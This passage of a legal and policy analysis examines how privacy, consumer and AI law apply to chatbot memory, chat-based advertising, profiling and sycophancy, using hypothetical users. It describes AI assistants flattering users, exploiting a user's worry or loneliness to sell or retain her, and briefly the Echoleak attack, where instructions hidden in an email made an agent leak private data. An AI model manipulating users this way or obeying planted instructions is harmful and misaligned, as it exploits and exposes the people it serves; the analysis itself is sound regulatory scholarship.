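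The model bill would also stop companies from creating such a classification, whereas the federal text restricts only its use. Under the federal text, a company could record that Nora worries too much, but it could not let that soften an answer about stomach pain unless she had asked for something like reassurance. Nora would struggle to prove a violation, since a soothing answer looks much the same whatever caused it. All the versions exempt processing for users' safety, so a company could still look for signs of suicidal thinking.

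The bill's limits on retention and sale cover chat logs but mostly leave out the profiles companies build from them. A company would have to delete a conversation after five years but could keep what it had inferred from it. The time limit is also generous, since no ChatGPT conversation is five years old yet. The ban on sale also applies to chat logs, even though the bill defines "sell" broadly enough to include personal data. A company could arguably sell a list of interests inferred from someone's chats, unless the rule on profiling happened to cover it.

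The rules on training are clearer. Companies could not train models on the chats of anyone they know or should know to be under 18, and they would need affirmative consent from adults. The request for consent would have to stand alone, refusing could not take more steps than agreeing, and continued use of the product would not count as agreement. This would reverse ChatGPT's current default, which requires users to opt out.

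A ban on retaliation supports these rights. A company could not refuse service, raise prices or provide a worse product because someone declined to have their data used for training or requested their chat logs. The ban does not protect a user who declines memory or deletes a profile. An assistant that knows nothing about a user can't tailor its answers to them, so some difference in quality is unavoidable, but the drafters could have prohibited higher prices for users without a profile.

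For American users, the bill's largest advance may be in enforcement. California's privacy act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches and leaves other violations to public authorities. The federal bill would give companies a good reason to answer requests for chat logs, because an injured user could sue for actual damages or up to $10,000 per violation of the data rules, whichever is greater. A court could multiply the award by up to five if the company acted knowingly.

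### Access to a chat log and access to a profile

Suppose Nora lives in a state with no privacy law, Congress passes the federal text, and she requests her chat log after the bad restaurant suggestion. The file shows her question about a sponge cake for a friend, the list of bakeries she got in reply, and her later request for a restaurant, with the reply recommending fresh pasta. It doesn't include the entry "Eats gluten", because that is stored in a separate database and never appeared in a conversation. If she could see her profile, she would spot the mistake at once, though she might need the chat log to work out where it came from.

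*Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans' Privacy* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, describes a right to "access and delete retained chat logs and personal data". The U.S. House of Representatives text is narrower. It lets users delete both but access only the chat logs. Nora could demand the deletion of an entry that she has no right to see. If she didn't know which entry was wrong, her safest course would be to have the whole profile deleted, including everything the assistant had got right.

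Her lawyer could also argue that the entry is part of a chat log, since the bill defines a chat log to include "output generated by" a chatbot and a language model wrote the entry. But the bill defines personal data separately, expressly includes inferences in that definition, and mentions personal data in the clause on deletion but not in the one on access. A court would probably conclude that Congress deliberately left inferences out of the right of access.

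The federal text grants access only to chat logs, which may be an accident of drafting. In June, Winters and colleagues added "and personal data" to the access right in the model bill. The federal text has the five-year limit from June but still has the narrower access right from January. Adding the same three words to the federal text would fix the problem.

None of the versions includes a right to correct information. Deletion is enough for many entries, since Nora isn't harmed if the assistant has no record of her favourite cuisine. But if it has recorded an allergy incorrectly, she needs the entry replaced, and she could only tell the assistant again and hope that it saved the correct information. The federal bill offers less on inspection and correction than the general laws that its supporters consider too weak. It would leave state laws in place if they protect users at least as well,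 so a Californian would keep the rights to see inferences and to have inaccurate information corrected.

### Controls on what enters memory

Rights to access and delete data help only after a company has stored it. Other proposals, which come more often from researchers and think tanks than from bills, would change how memory works.

The simplest limit is to keep memory off until the user turns it on. Legislators have mostly pursued this kind of limit for children. California's SB 1119, which the governor signed in 2026, sets a memory default for them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) proposes "time and memory limits" on minors' accounts, on the theory that chatbots become less safe in long conversations. Representative Becca Balint's Addictive Design Act goes further, listing the storage and use of personal information from earlier conversations among potentially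 addictive features that companies could not offer to minors, as Prokerala's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports. New America suggests a milder limit for everyone, which is to offer "memory-free" modes in settings such as health care, law and government services.

An opt-in rule would make European law more certain, because a company could no longer switch memory on and argue afterwards that it had a legitimate interest. The drawback is that some people who would benefit from memory would never find the setting to turn it on. Nora would have to mention her allergy every time she asked about food, and if she forgot, the assistant might send her to the same pasta restaurant. Providers would also lose many of the profiles that make it hard for users to leave their products.

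A notice each time the assistant saves something would help users catch errors earlier. Under the GDPR, a company explains its practices in general terms when it collects data. A specific notice, such as "Saved: eats gluten", would reach Nora just after she asked about the cake, when she could easily spot the mistake. Claude already shows a notice for sensitive subjects, so such notices are feasible, but the People-First texts do not require them. They suit background summaries less well, because the system writes those after the conversation ends and the user would not see the notice until the next one. If notices appeared several times a day, users would probably learn to dismiss them, as they do with cookie banners.

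Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, propose a standing rule instead. They argue that existing controls come at the wrong time. Users who turn memory off lose everything useful in it, a temporary chat works only if they choose it before the conversation starts, and they have to find individual entries to delete them. Their prototype, FENCE, lets users choose from 15 categories of information that survey respondents wanted an assistant to forget. Some, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, fall outside the GDPR's special categories. When a conversation touches a chosen category, the assistant can use the information in its replies at the time, but the software keeps the conversation out of memory unless the user overrides the rule.

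The 15 people who tried FENCE found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards, which is encouraging, though the test was very small. Its design also has two drawbacks. The software has to examine every chat for exactly the subjects the user considers private, and it excludes whole conversations. If Nora blocked health information and then mentioned her allergy while planning a dinner party, the assistant would not save the guest list or the menu either.

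### Labels, sources, expiry and separation

A label on each entry could show whether the user stated it or the system inferred it. The People-First clause on input data would make some such label necessary in practice, because a company could not treat inferences differently without knowing which entries were inferred. Nora can already ask a company under Article 15 where its data came from, but with a label she would not have to ask. Many entries, however, are partly stated and partly inferred. For the entry "Recovering from knee surgery", Dana had stated that she had the operation, but the system had assumed she was recovering, and a single label would hide that. Companies would also have to sort or delete old entries whose origin they never recorded.

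Linking each answer to the memory entries behind it would help users trace mistakes they notice only through bad advice. New America wants agents to keep signed logs of their actions and accessible audit trails, with plain-language reasons for actions such as decisions on public benefits or financial recommendations. A consumer version could show "Based on: eats gluten" under a restaurant suggestion. In Europe, the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers automated decisions with significant effects, so links on everyday answers would add a new protection.

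The cost of complying with such rules depends on what they require. A company can easily record which memory entries it placed in the model's context. Working out which entries changed the answer is much harder. The most direct method is to regenerate the answer without each entry in turn, so 40 entries would require 40 extra answers to one question. A sensible rule would require companies to disclose the list of entries and forbid them from presenting it as an explanation of the model's reasoning.

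Proposed expiry periods vary widely. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests deleting conversation history automatically after three months. New America proposes default limits for sensitive categories such as health and finance, which users could choose to extend. The GDPR already forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, but a fixed period would avoid disputes over what counts as need. A three-month rule would have deleted Dana's packing question by about the time of the trip to Snowdonia, but it would have deleted the entry about the knee only if it covered memory entries as well as chats.

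The same rule would make the assistant forget Nora's allergy, which she will have for life. Both are health data, so a limit for each category would treat them the same. It would be better to date individual entries and ask the user before deleting anything that affects safety. OpenAI's revision of notes about past trips suggests that software can do some of this dating, though that means making more inferences about the user.

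New America also recommends keeping memories separate by user, session and tool. The software would then enforce the GDPR's rule on purposes, and the request for a physical therapist would stay out of the insurance recommendation unless the user moved it there. Separation would also improve security, because an agent that could read only the memory for its current task would have less to leak. New America cites Echoleak, an attack in which instructions hidden in an email caused an agent to leak private information from earlier conversations.

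Strictly separating memory by session would abolish it, since memory exists to carry information between sessions. Separating it by subject or app is more practical and would stop the kind of sharing Meta allows between linked accounts. But users would have to repeat themselves more often or decide which facts belong in several places. Nora's allergy, for example, matters for recipes, travel and medical questions, and a system that filed it only under health would recommend the pasta again.

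### Functional deletion as a legal standard

The federal text would require companies to "delete" data on request but does not define the word. If Nora deleted the cake chat, the company could plausibly remove the conversation and keep "Eats gluten" as separate personal data. If she deleted the entry but left the chat, the background process could infer it again a week later. A functional deletion standard would prevent both outcomes by requiring the company to ensure that nobody could retrieve the information and that it no longer affected answers. The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR may well require this already, but in practice Nora has to find each copy herself. Functional deletion would make the company responsible for finding them.

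Regulators could test compliance without seeing the company's databases. They could tell an assistant a set of facts, delete half of them, and ask questions whose answers should then change. In Ellis's small trial of this method, Gemini kept a trace of the deleted fact about her cats, so it would fail a strict version of the standard. Such tests can show that deletion has failed but can't prove that it has succeeded, since a deleted fact might still influence the answer to a question the testers didn't ask. Regulators would still need some power to inspect the stored data.

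To comply, a company would have to record which chats each entry came from. It would also have to rewrite a summary based on 50 conversations whenever the user deleted one of them. This would burden small companies most. The California State Assembly's *SB 1119* analysis reports that the American Innovators Network made a similar objection about startups to California's law as a whole. Users who deleted an old chat could also lose details they still wanted, with no way to recover them.

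Legislators would also have to settle some exceptions. A strict standard would prohibit OpenAI from keeping its 30-day log of deleted memories at all, but a short grace period seems reasonable if the assistant can't use the log. Information is harder to remove once it has entered a model's weights. Realistically, the standard could apply in full to the stored profile, but it could cover weights only if chats were never used for training.

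### How common such rules are

There are many chatbot bills, but few seem to deal with any of this. In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 of them in 34 states, and by November the group's tracker listed nearly 126 in 37 states. Nearly every bill in the March survey would require companies to tell users that they are not talking to a person, and almost every bill then advancing had rules on detecting and responding to signs of harm. Data protection was a newer subject. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) found that such rules ranged from encryption and limits on collection to bans on selling chat logs, while a smaller group restricted training on minors' data.

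The tracker has columns for limits on training, advertising, and collection or sharing, but none for access, correction or memory settings. Some bills may contain such provisions, as California's law does for children, but they are evidently not common enough to have their own category. About half of the bills in the March survey focused on companion chatbots, so many might not cover the profile that a general assistant such as ChatGPT keeps.

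New York's 2025 law defines companion chatbots partly by whether they retain information about users across sessions. Memory therefore helps determine which companies must disclose that their chatbot is not human and have a procedure for users at risk of suicide. In its account of the law, the FPF mentions no right for those users to see what the chatbot has retained.

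## The case for policing commercial use through consumer law

Rights to see and correct a profile do little to stop a company from using it to sell things, since an accurate profile is more useful to a seller than a wrong one. Some consumer advocates therefore worry less about what an assistant remembers than about how its provider uses the information to sell, set prices or keep customers from leaving. Consumer law regulates this conduct whether the assistant relies on a saved list, a background summary or a search through old chats, so a company couldn't escape it by redesigning its memory feature.

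### Advertising based on chats

On October 1, 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI, typed or spoken, to choose the posts and advertisements they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking then sees ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show ads. At launch, the change did not apply in the EU or Britain.

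According to EPIC's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), a letter signed by 36 organisations, Meta launched its generative AI features in September 2023 but disclosed the use of chats for advertising only two years later. Its statements in between, including the January 2025 post about a more personalised assistant, mentioned training on chats but not advertising. The signatories also objected that Meta offered no basic way to opt out.

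OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT, and in February it began testing them with US adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Labelled ads appear below the answer. OpenAI said that it matches them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads, and that users can turn this personalisation off. It promised that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers cannot see chats or memories, and that no ads appear next to sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

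Under both companies' plans, something a user says in one conversation can determine which ad they see in a later one. Neither plan lets advertisers pay to change the answer. That limit probably matters more to users than where the ad appears, because people can learn to skip a labelled ad but can't tell which sentence of an answer someone has paid for. For now the limit depends largely on the companies' own promises, though breaking a promise to consumers is the kind of conduct consumer law handles best.

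### Misleading and aggressive practices in EU law

Suppose Nora's assistant earns a commission on a €90 home test for food intolerances. Her profile contains the entry "Tends to worry too much about symptoms". When she mentions being tired, the assistant recommends the test because the entry suggests she will buy it.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it deceives the average consumer or leaves out information the consumer needs. The practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The Court of Justice reads this term broadly and has held that even entering a shop counts, so following a link to the seller's website probably does too.

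If the assistant tells Nora that the test can explain her tiredness, and it can't, the statement is misleading. Hiding the commission would be a misleading omission, because Article 7 requires traders to make their commercial intent clear unless it is obvious from the context. A 2019 amendment also added undisclosed paid placement in search results to the directive's blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A court might well treat the answer to "Which test should I buy?" as search results. These are fairly easy cases, and whether the assistant remembers anything about Nora makes no difference to them.

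The case is harder if the assistant labels the recommendation as paid and everything it says about the test is true. The remaining objection is that it chose Nora, and the moment, because she was worried. Article 8 prohibits aggressive practices, including "undue influence", which the directive defines as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists factors for courts to consider, including whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

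A provider that knows Nora's fears and uses them without her realising plausibly has a position of power. Pressure is harder to show. One friendly suggestion is hardly pressure, but bringing up the test every time she mentions a symptom might be. An ordinary tendency to worry may also not be grave enough, though a recent cancer diagnosis surely would be. The company might add that none of its staff knew about the worry because it was recorded only in its software. A court would probably reject this defence, since accepting it would let any trader exploit people lawfully by automating the work.

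Courts also normally ask how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. They can consider the average member of a vulnerable group instead, but the directive defines such groups by infirmity, age or credulity. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions, which makes the standard a little more realistic. The standard still suits mass advertising better than a system that adjusts its pitch to one person, because a pitch written around Nora's fears might not affect the average consumer.

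### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the agency (FTC) tests for each separately. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Under a definition Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

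The hidden commission would also be deceptive under this test. If OpenAI secretly let an advertiser change ChatGPT's answers, the case would be even simpler, because OpenAI has promised not to. The labelled recommendation is harder to challenge than in Europe, because Section 5 has no separate rule on aggressive practices and the FTC would have to prove unfairness. The FTC can treat a small loss to many people as a substantial injury, so $90 each could be enough. But the company would reply that Nora could have ignored a labelled recommendation or turned off personalisation. The FTC's best answer is that people can't avoid an influence they don't know about. Nora knows from the label that someone paid for the recommendation, but not that the assistant made it because she worries.

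In their letter of October 30, 2025, the 36 organisations asked the FTC to apply both tests to Meta. They argued that Meta's plan was deceptive because people reasonably expect private chats to stay out of advertising unless the company clearly says otherwise and gets their opt-in consent. They called the plan unfair because users could not reasonably avoid harms such as loss of privacy, discrimination through profiling and a chilling effect on what they say.

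The deception argument is stronger for the two years when Meta did not mention advertising than for the period since. Meta emailed users that it would "start using your interactions with AIs to personalize your experiences and ads". The organisations considered this notice too brief, but a court might find it clear enough. Their unfairness argument relies on harms that are real but hard to measure, and Meta would probably focus its defence there.

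The letter's most practical argument concerns a 2020 FTC order against Facebook, now Meta. For each new or modified practice involving consumer data, Meta must assess the privacy risks, document its safeguards and keep records for review. It also must not misrepresent how private it keeps information. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties if the company violates an order. The 2020 order came with a $5 billion penalty for violating an earlier one. The organisations wanted the FTC to say publicly whether it had reviewed Meta's risk assessment for chat-based advertising, and to make Meta suspend the plan during an investigation. They also asked it to resume work on a 2023 proposal that would stop Meta from making money from minors' data.

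They also asked for guidance that would have affected every provider by treating chat data as presumptively sensitive. Companies would need opt-in consent to use adults' chats for advertising and could not use minors' chats at all. Guidance does not bind courts, but it would make it harder for other companies to argue that they had misunderstood the law.

The FTC had already begun to study companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from users' engagement, what they do with personal information from chats and how they monitor harm. When it announced the inquiry, it said chatbots communicate "like a friend or confidant", which may lead users to trust them. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the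 law. Such studies usually lead to a report rather than penalties, and they can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. If the FTC took no action over the test kit, an American user in Nora's position would have to rely on state consumer law, which often allows private lawsuits.

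### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The Commission acknowledges that the directive predates "the data and attention economy", but its proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), COM(2026) 1100, keeps the directive's general tests, so much of the analysis of Nora's test kit would stay the same. A new chapter adds more specific duties. Breaching any of them would automatically be unfair, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so regulators would not have to argue about the average consumer. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

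Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or operating an online interface in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including the providers of ChatGPT and Replika. It comes with a blacklist of ten dark patterns, which are designs that impair a user's ability to make a free and informed choice. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives examples such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Article 29 would prohibit conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter.

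A confusing memory switch would clearly be part of the interface, but it is less clear whether the conversation would be. Suppose a user tries to cancel a companion app and the chatbot answers, "But you told me I'm the only one who listens." This could deter the user as effectively as a hidden cancel button, and the word "operating" arguably covers it. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding such appeals to the blacklist, which Article 10 would let it do without a new law.

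Article 12 would probably make the biggest difference for assistants with memory. It prohibits advertising based on profiling if the trader uses special category data, or knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. The Digital Services Act already restricts such ads on online platforms, but a one-to-one chat with an assistant does not fit its definition of a platform well. Under Article 12, a provider could not use "Allergic to gluten" to target an ad at Nora. If the article works like the existing rule for platforms, her consent would not change this. If a court read special category data as broadly as in *OT*, the provider could not use "Buys gluten-free flour" either. Article 12 would turn Meta and OpenAI's promises about health and politics into stricter legal duties. An ad based only on Nora's latest message might escape the ban, because matching an ad to a message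 arguably is not profiling, but an ad based on her stored profile would be much harder to defend.

EU law already requires online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Article 13 of the proposal would also prohibit prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. A companion app could violate this by charging more to users whose chats show that they are lonely and depend on it. In most purchases through an assistant, though, a separate shop sets the price and has never seen the profile. The article would matter more if assistants began to sell products themselves or passed information about users to sellers.

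Neither article would require traders to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that the bans are narrower than they first appear. This is true for an ordinary web shop, which can truthfully say it knows little about its customers. A provider whose assistant has stored "Starts secondary school in September" about a user would find it harder to claim ignorance, although it might still deny that a line written by its software counts as knowledge.

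A clarification in Article 3 may be as important as the new bans for companies that profit from keeping people in a conversation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. A companion chatbot could then break the law by manipulating someone into staying online, even if they never bought anything.

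Article 17 covers addictive features. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the term had not appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this autumn. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the features include autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. The main duty is to let users turn them off. The Commission considered having them off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action, 58% preferred an opt-in. People chose whether to respond, so this is weak evidence of what consumers in general want, but it does show that many supporters of regulation wanted more than the Commission proposed.

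Most assistants already let users turn memory off, but that would not help someone who wants an assistant to remember the allergy but not use the worrying to sell things. A separate switch for each purpose would suit that user better. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that off switches will fail as cookie banners did, with users tiring of the choices and companies then using their frustration to argue for weaker rules. She also asks for clarification that a feature can be unlawful manipulation even if the user could have turned it off. Without that clarification, the provider in the test kit example could cite Nora's settings as a complete defence.

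The proposal also covers AI agents that act for consumers, but the stricter rule on chatbots is in a separate proposal for children, the KIDS Act of September 2026. The act would require companion and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

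The Commission would gain the power to investigate widespread violations itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases, national authorities could still impose fines, with a maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes central enforcement as the more important reason for replacing the directive, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. For AI companies, this could be a significant difference from the GDPR, under which most of them answer mainly to the Irish regulator.

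The new bans on advertising and pricing would not regulate memory itself. They would not give Nora access to her profile or limit how long a company keeps it, and they would still allow companies to advertise to adults based on anything in memory that is not special category data.

### The missing ban on exploiting vulnerability

Suppose Nora's profile includes the line "Afraid of losing her job", and the assistant shows her an ad for an expensive loan. Fear of unemployment is not special category data, so Article 12 would not stop the ad, even though a lender could exploit this fear far more easily than a gluten allergy.

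Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists targeting that takes advantage of consumers' vulnerabilities, such as ads that exploit money troubles or negative mental states, among the main findings of the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law. The new proposal also describes its mandate as covering online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one.

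Campaigners had asked for more. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) called for the law to presume that addictive design is unfair when it uses emotional profiling, so the company would have to justify it. The DSA Observatory (2026) argued that practices such as "hyperpersonalisation" come from an imbalance of power between traders and consumers, and that rules about individual decisions cannot adequately address them. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, called the proposal a missed opportunity because it leaves online tracking and the trade in personal data largely untouched. A 570-page study for the Commission had described how existing law fails to control them.

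Defenders of the proposal can answer that the general rules still prohibit exploitation. The new Article 5 would extend vulnerability beyond disability, age and credulity to any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, and not only membership of a category, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, however, argues that money problems, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and objects that under the proposal "being vulnerable is no longer enough". Nora's fear of losing her job might be ordinary anxiety, and a regulator would have to prove that it was grave enough to qualify.

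A broad ban on using vulnerability to target ads could block helpful ads as well as ads for loans. People who fear losing their jobs, for example, may benefit from ads for training or free debt advice. Companies might also have to look for signs of vulnerability to avoid exploiting it, which would mean more profiling. A narrower ban could avoid most of these problems by prohibiting companies from targeting ads for credit, gambling or unproven health products at people because of distress or hardship they had revealed to an assistant. The provider already holds the chats where this was revealed, so it would not need to collect more data about the user.

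Industry opposed the project from the start. According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already addresses the harms. They are right that the law covers hidden commissions and false claims, but enforcement has been weak. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, the European consumer organisation BEUC cites a 2022 study in which 97% of the most popular websites and apps had at least one dark pattern. Some of those patterns may have been legal, but the directive had been in force for well over a decade and evidently had not deterred many companies.

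### Profiles that users cannot take with them

Memory can also discourage customers from leaving, even without advertising or manipulation. The longer Nora uses an assistant, the more information it stores about her diet, work and unfinished projects. A rival would start with none of this, so she might accept a higher price or more ads rather than explain everything again. Economists call this lock-in, and it is likely to be stronger in a companion app such as Replika, where leaving can mean losing the history of a relationship.

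Current consumer law deals with lock-in only to a limited extent. When judging whether a practice is aggressive, a court can consider "onerous or disproportionate" barriers that a trader imposes on customers who want to switch. Hiding the export button from anyone who had started to cancel might count as such a barrier, but failing to build an export tool probably would not.

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a more direct right to obtain, in a structured, machine-readable format, the data they have provided to a company. They can then pass it to another company, or have it sent there directly where technically feasible. European regulators interpret "provided" to include data that a company observes while someone uses its service, but not conclusions it draws from that data. Nora could therefore take her chats and saved instructions, but not necessarily the background summary, which may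 be the most useful part to a new assistant. Article 15 would entitle her to a copy of the summary, but does not guarantee a format that another company's software can use.

Article 20 also applies only if the company relies on consent or a contract, so a provider that justifies memory by legitimate interests doesn't have to offer portability. The Digital Omnibus could make this problem worse, since it would give companies more confidence in relying on legitimate interests for AI. Even when the right applies, rivals don't have to accept the exported file.

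The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for gatekeepers, the large platforms the Commission designates. It requires them to offer continuous, real-time portability for data that users provide or generate on designated services. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, notes that the Act also limits gatekeepers' use of personal data for targeted advertising without consent. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services the Commission can designate, but the first designations, in 2023, included none. Google and Meta were among the first gatekeepers, for services such as search and social networks. The Act could therefore affect what Gemini takes from a user's search history but do little to help that user move a Gemini profile elsewhere.

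Companies have begun to offer their own tools for moving an assistant's memories, mainly to attract each other's customers. Anthropic gives new users a prompt that asks their old assistant to write out what it remembers about them, and they paste the reply into Claude. In 2026, Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini that can also import a file of old chats. These tools are quick and require no cooperation from the previous provider.

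A profile moved in this way is only as complete as the old assistant's reply. Ellis found gaps in Gemini's replies, so an import could lose information without the user noticing. It could also carry over mistakes. If Nora's old assistant still had the entry "Eats gluten", the new one would receive it without the cake chat it came from. Importing the chats themselves would preserve that evidence, but the new assistant would have to draw its own conclusions from them and might repeat the error.

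Better data portability would make it easier for Nora to leave a company that used her worries to sell her things. But it would also create a second copy of her profile, and unless she deleted the original, both companies could use her data for advertising.

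## The case for rules on behavioural effects

Suppose Nora moves to another city and tells her assistant that she feels left out by her old friends. The application saves "Feels left out by friends". The entry is accurate, Nora agreed to let the application remember her, and she can read the entry on the settings page. A month later she asks whether to travel back for her friend Tom's birthday. The assistant replies that her friends clearly don't appreciate her and that she deserves a quiet evening at home. She spends the evening at home, chatting with the assistant.

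Privacy rights don't help her much, because there is no error to correct and deleting the entry would remove information that a better assistant could have used to encourage her to go. Consumer law doesn't help much either, since nobody sold her anything, although the Digital Fairness Act would treat her decision to keep chatting as a transactional one. People who want rules on behavioural effects argue that the law should also control how an assistant treats its users. They worry most about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of good advice, and about designs that make people dependent.

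The GDPR has one provision that might apply to the birthday, its fairness principle. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this principle forbids companies from processing personal data in ways that are unjustifiably detrimental, unexpected or misleading. A regulator could argue that using someone's loneliness to keep her from her friends is all three. However, the European Data Protection Board's examples of unfairness include dark patterns that lead people into bad choices about their data, and Nora's choice was about a party rather than her data.

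### The attorneys general's letter

On December 9, 2025, 42 American attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Replika's maker Luka and several other companies (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns" that "subvert or impair people's autonomy" (Attorneys General, 2025). The term usually describes part of an interface, such as a hidden cancel link. Applying it to an assistant's answers extends a familiar idea from consumer law to the conversation itself.

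They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides flattery, it includes validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. They blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people rate highly. If a developer gives too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, the model can learn to please people rather than inform them.

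The letter lists four kinds of state law that the companies may be violating: duties to warn users of risks, rules against defective products, bans on unfair or deceptive practices, and protections for children's privacy online. It also makes 16 demands, which the companies had until January 16, 2026 to accept. The demands include outside audits, published test results, a permanent warning on the chat screen, a procedure for recalling dangerous models, and separating decisions about revenue from decisions about safety.

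None of the letter's 16 demands concerns memory, the feature that lets a chatbot adapt its flattery to one person. The omission is understandable, because a chatbot can also flatter a first-time user. No court has to accept the letter's reading of "dark pattern". Its evidence consists largely of press reports and lawsuits about deaths, psychosis and violence, which show that the possible harm is grave, but not how often it happens or how much of it the chatbots caused.

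According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. A state could make these central allegations about a chatbot that remembered nothing between conversations.

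The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint lists persistent memory of intimate details among the design features that they say fostered his dependence on ChatGPT. They treat memory as part of a defective product, so their argument does not depend on whether the stored details were accurate or whether he had consented.

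### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices outright and has applied since February 2025. Two of the bans concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use manipulative techniques on anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit particular vulnerabilities. Each ban has several conditions, and a regulator must show that all of them are met.

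Article 5(1)(a) applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too fast to notice, work below awareness and have little to do with chat. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the Commission's guidelines, manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. Using Nora's loneliness to keep her chatting fits this description fairly well.

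The guidelines apply the ban even where the company did not mean to manipulate anyone, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. They make an exception if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate measures to prevent and reduce it. Ordinary sycophancy may well fall within this exception, because it is typically a side effect of training and a large developer can usually point to some work on reducing it.

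The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and they decide something they otherwise would not have. The guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion, which can appeal to emotions as long as it is transparent and accurate. As under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator need only show that the technique is likely to have this effect. The Future of Privacy Forum questions whether the directive's average-consumer standard suits highly personalised messages, so a regulator could perhaps ask how the message would affect someone with Nora's profile.

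Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link from the technique through the behaviour to the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Missing one birthday is surely not significant. But under the guidelines, regulators should consider duration, reversibility, the person's vulnerability and cumulative effects, so a year of similar answers that left Nora without friends might be. It would then be hard to show that the answers isolated her, because she had already moved away and felt left out before the assistant said anything.

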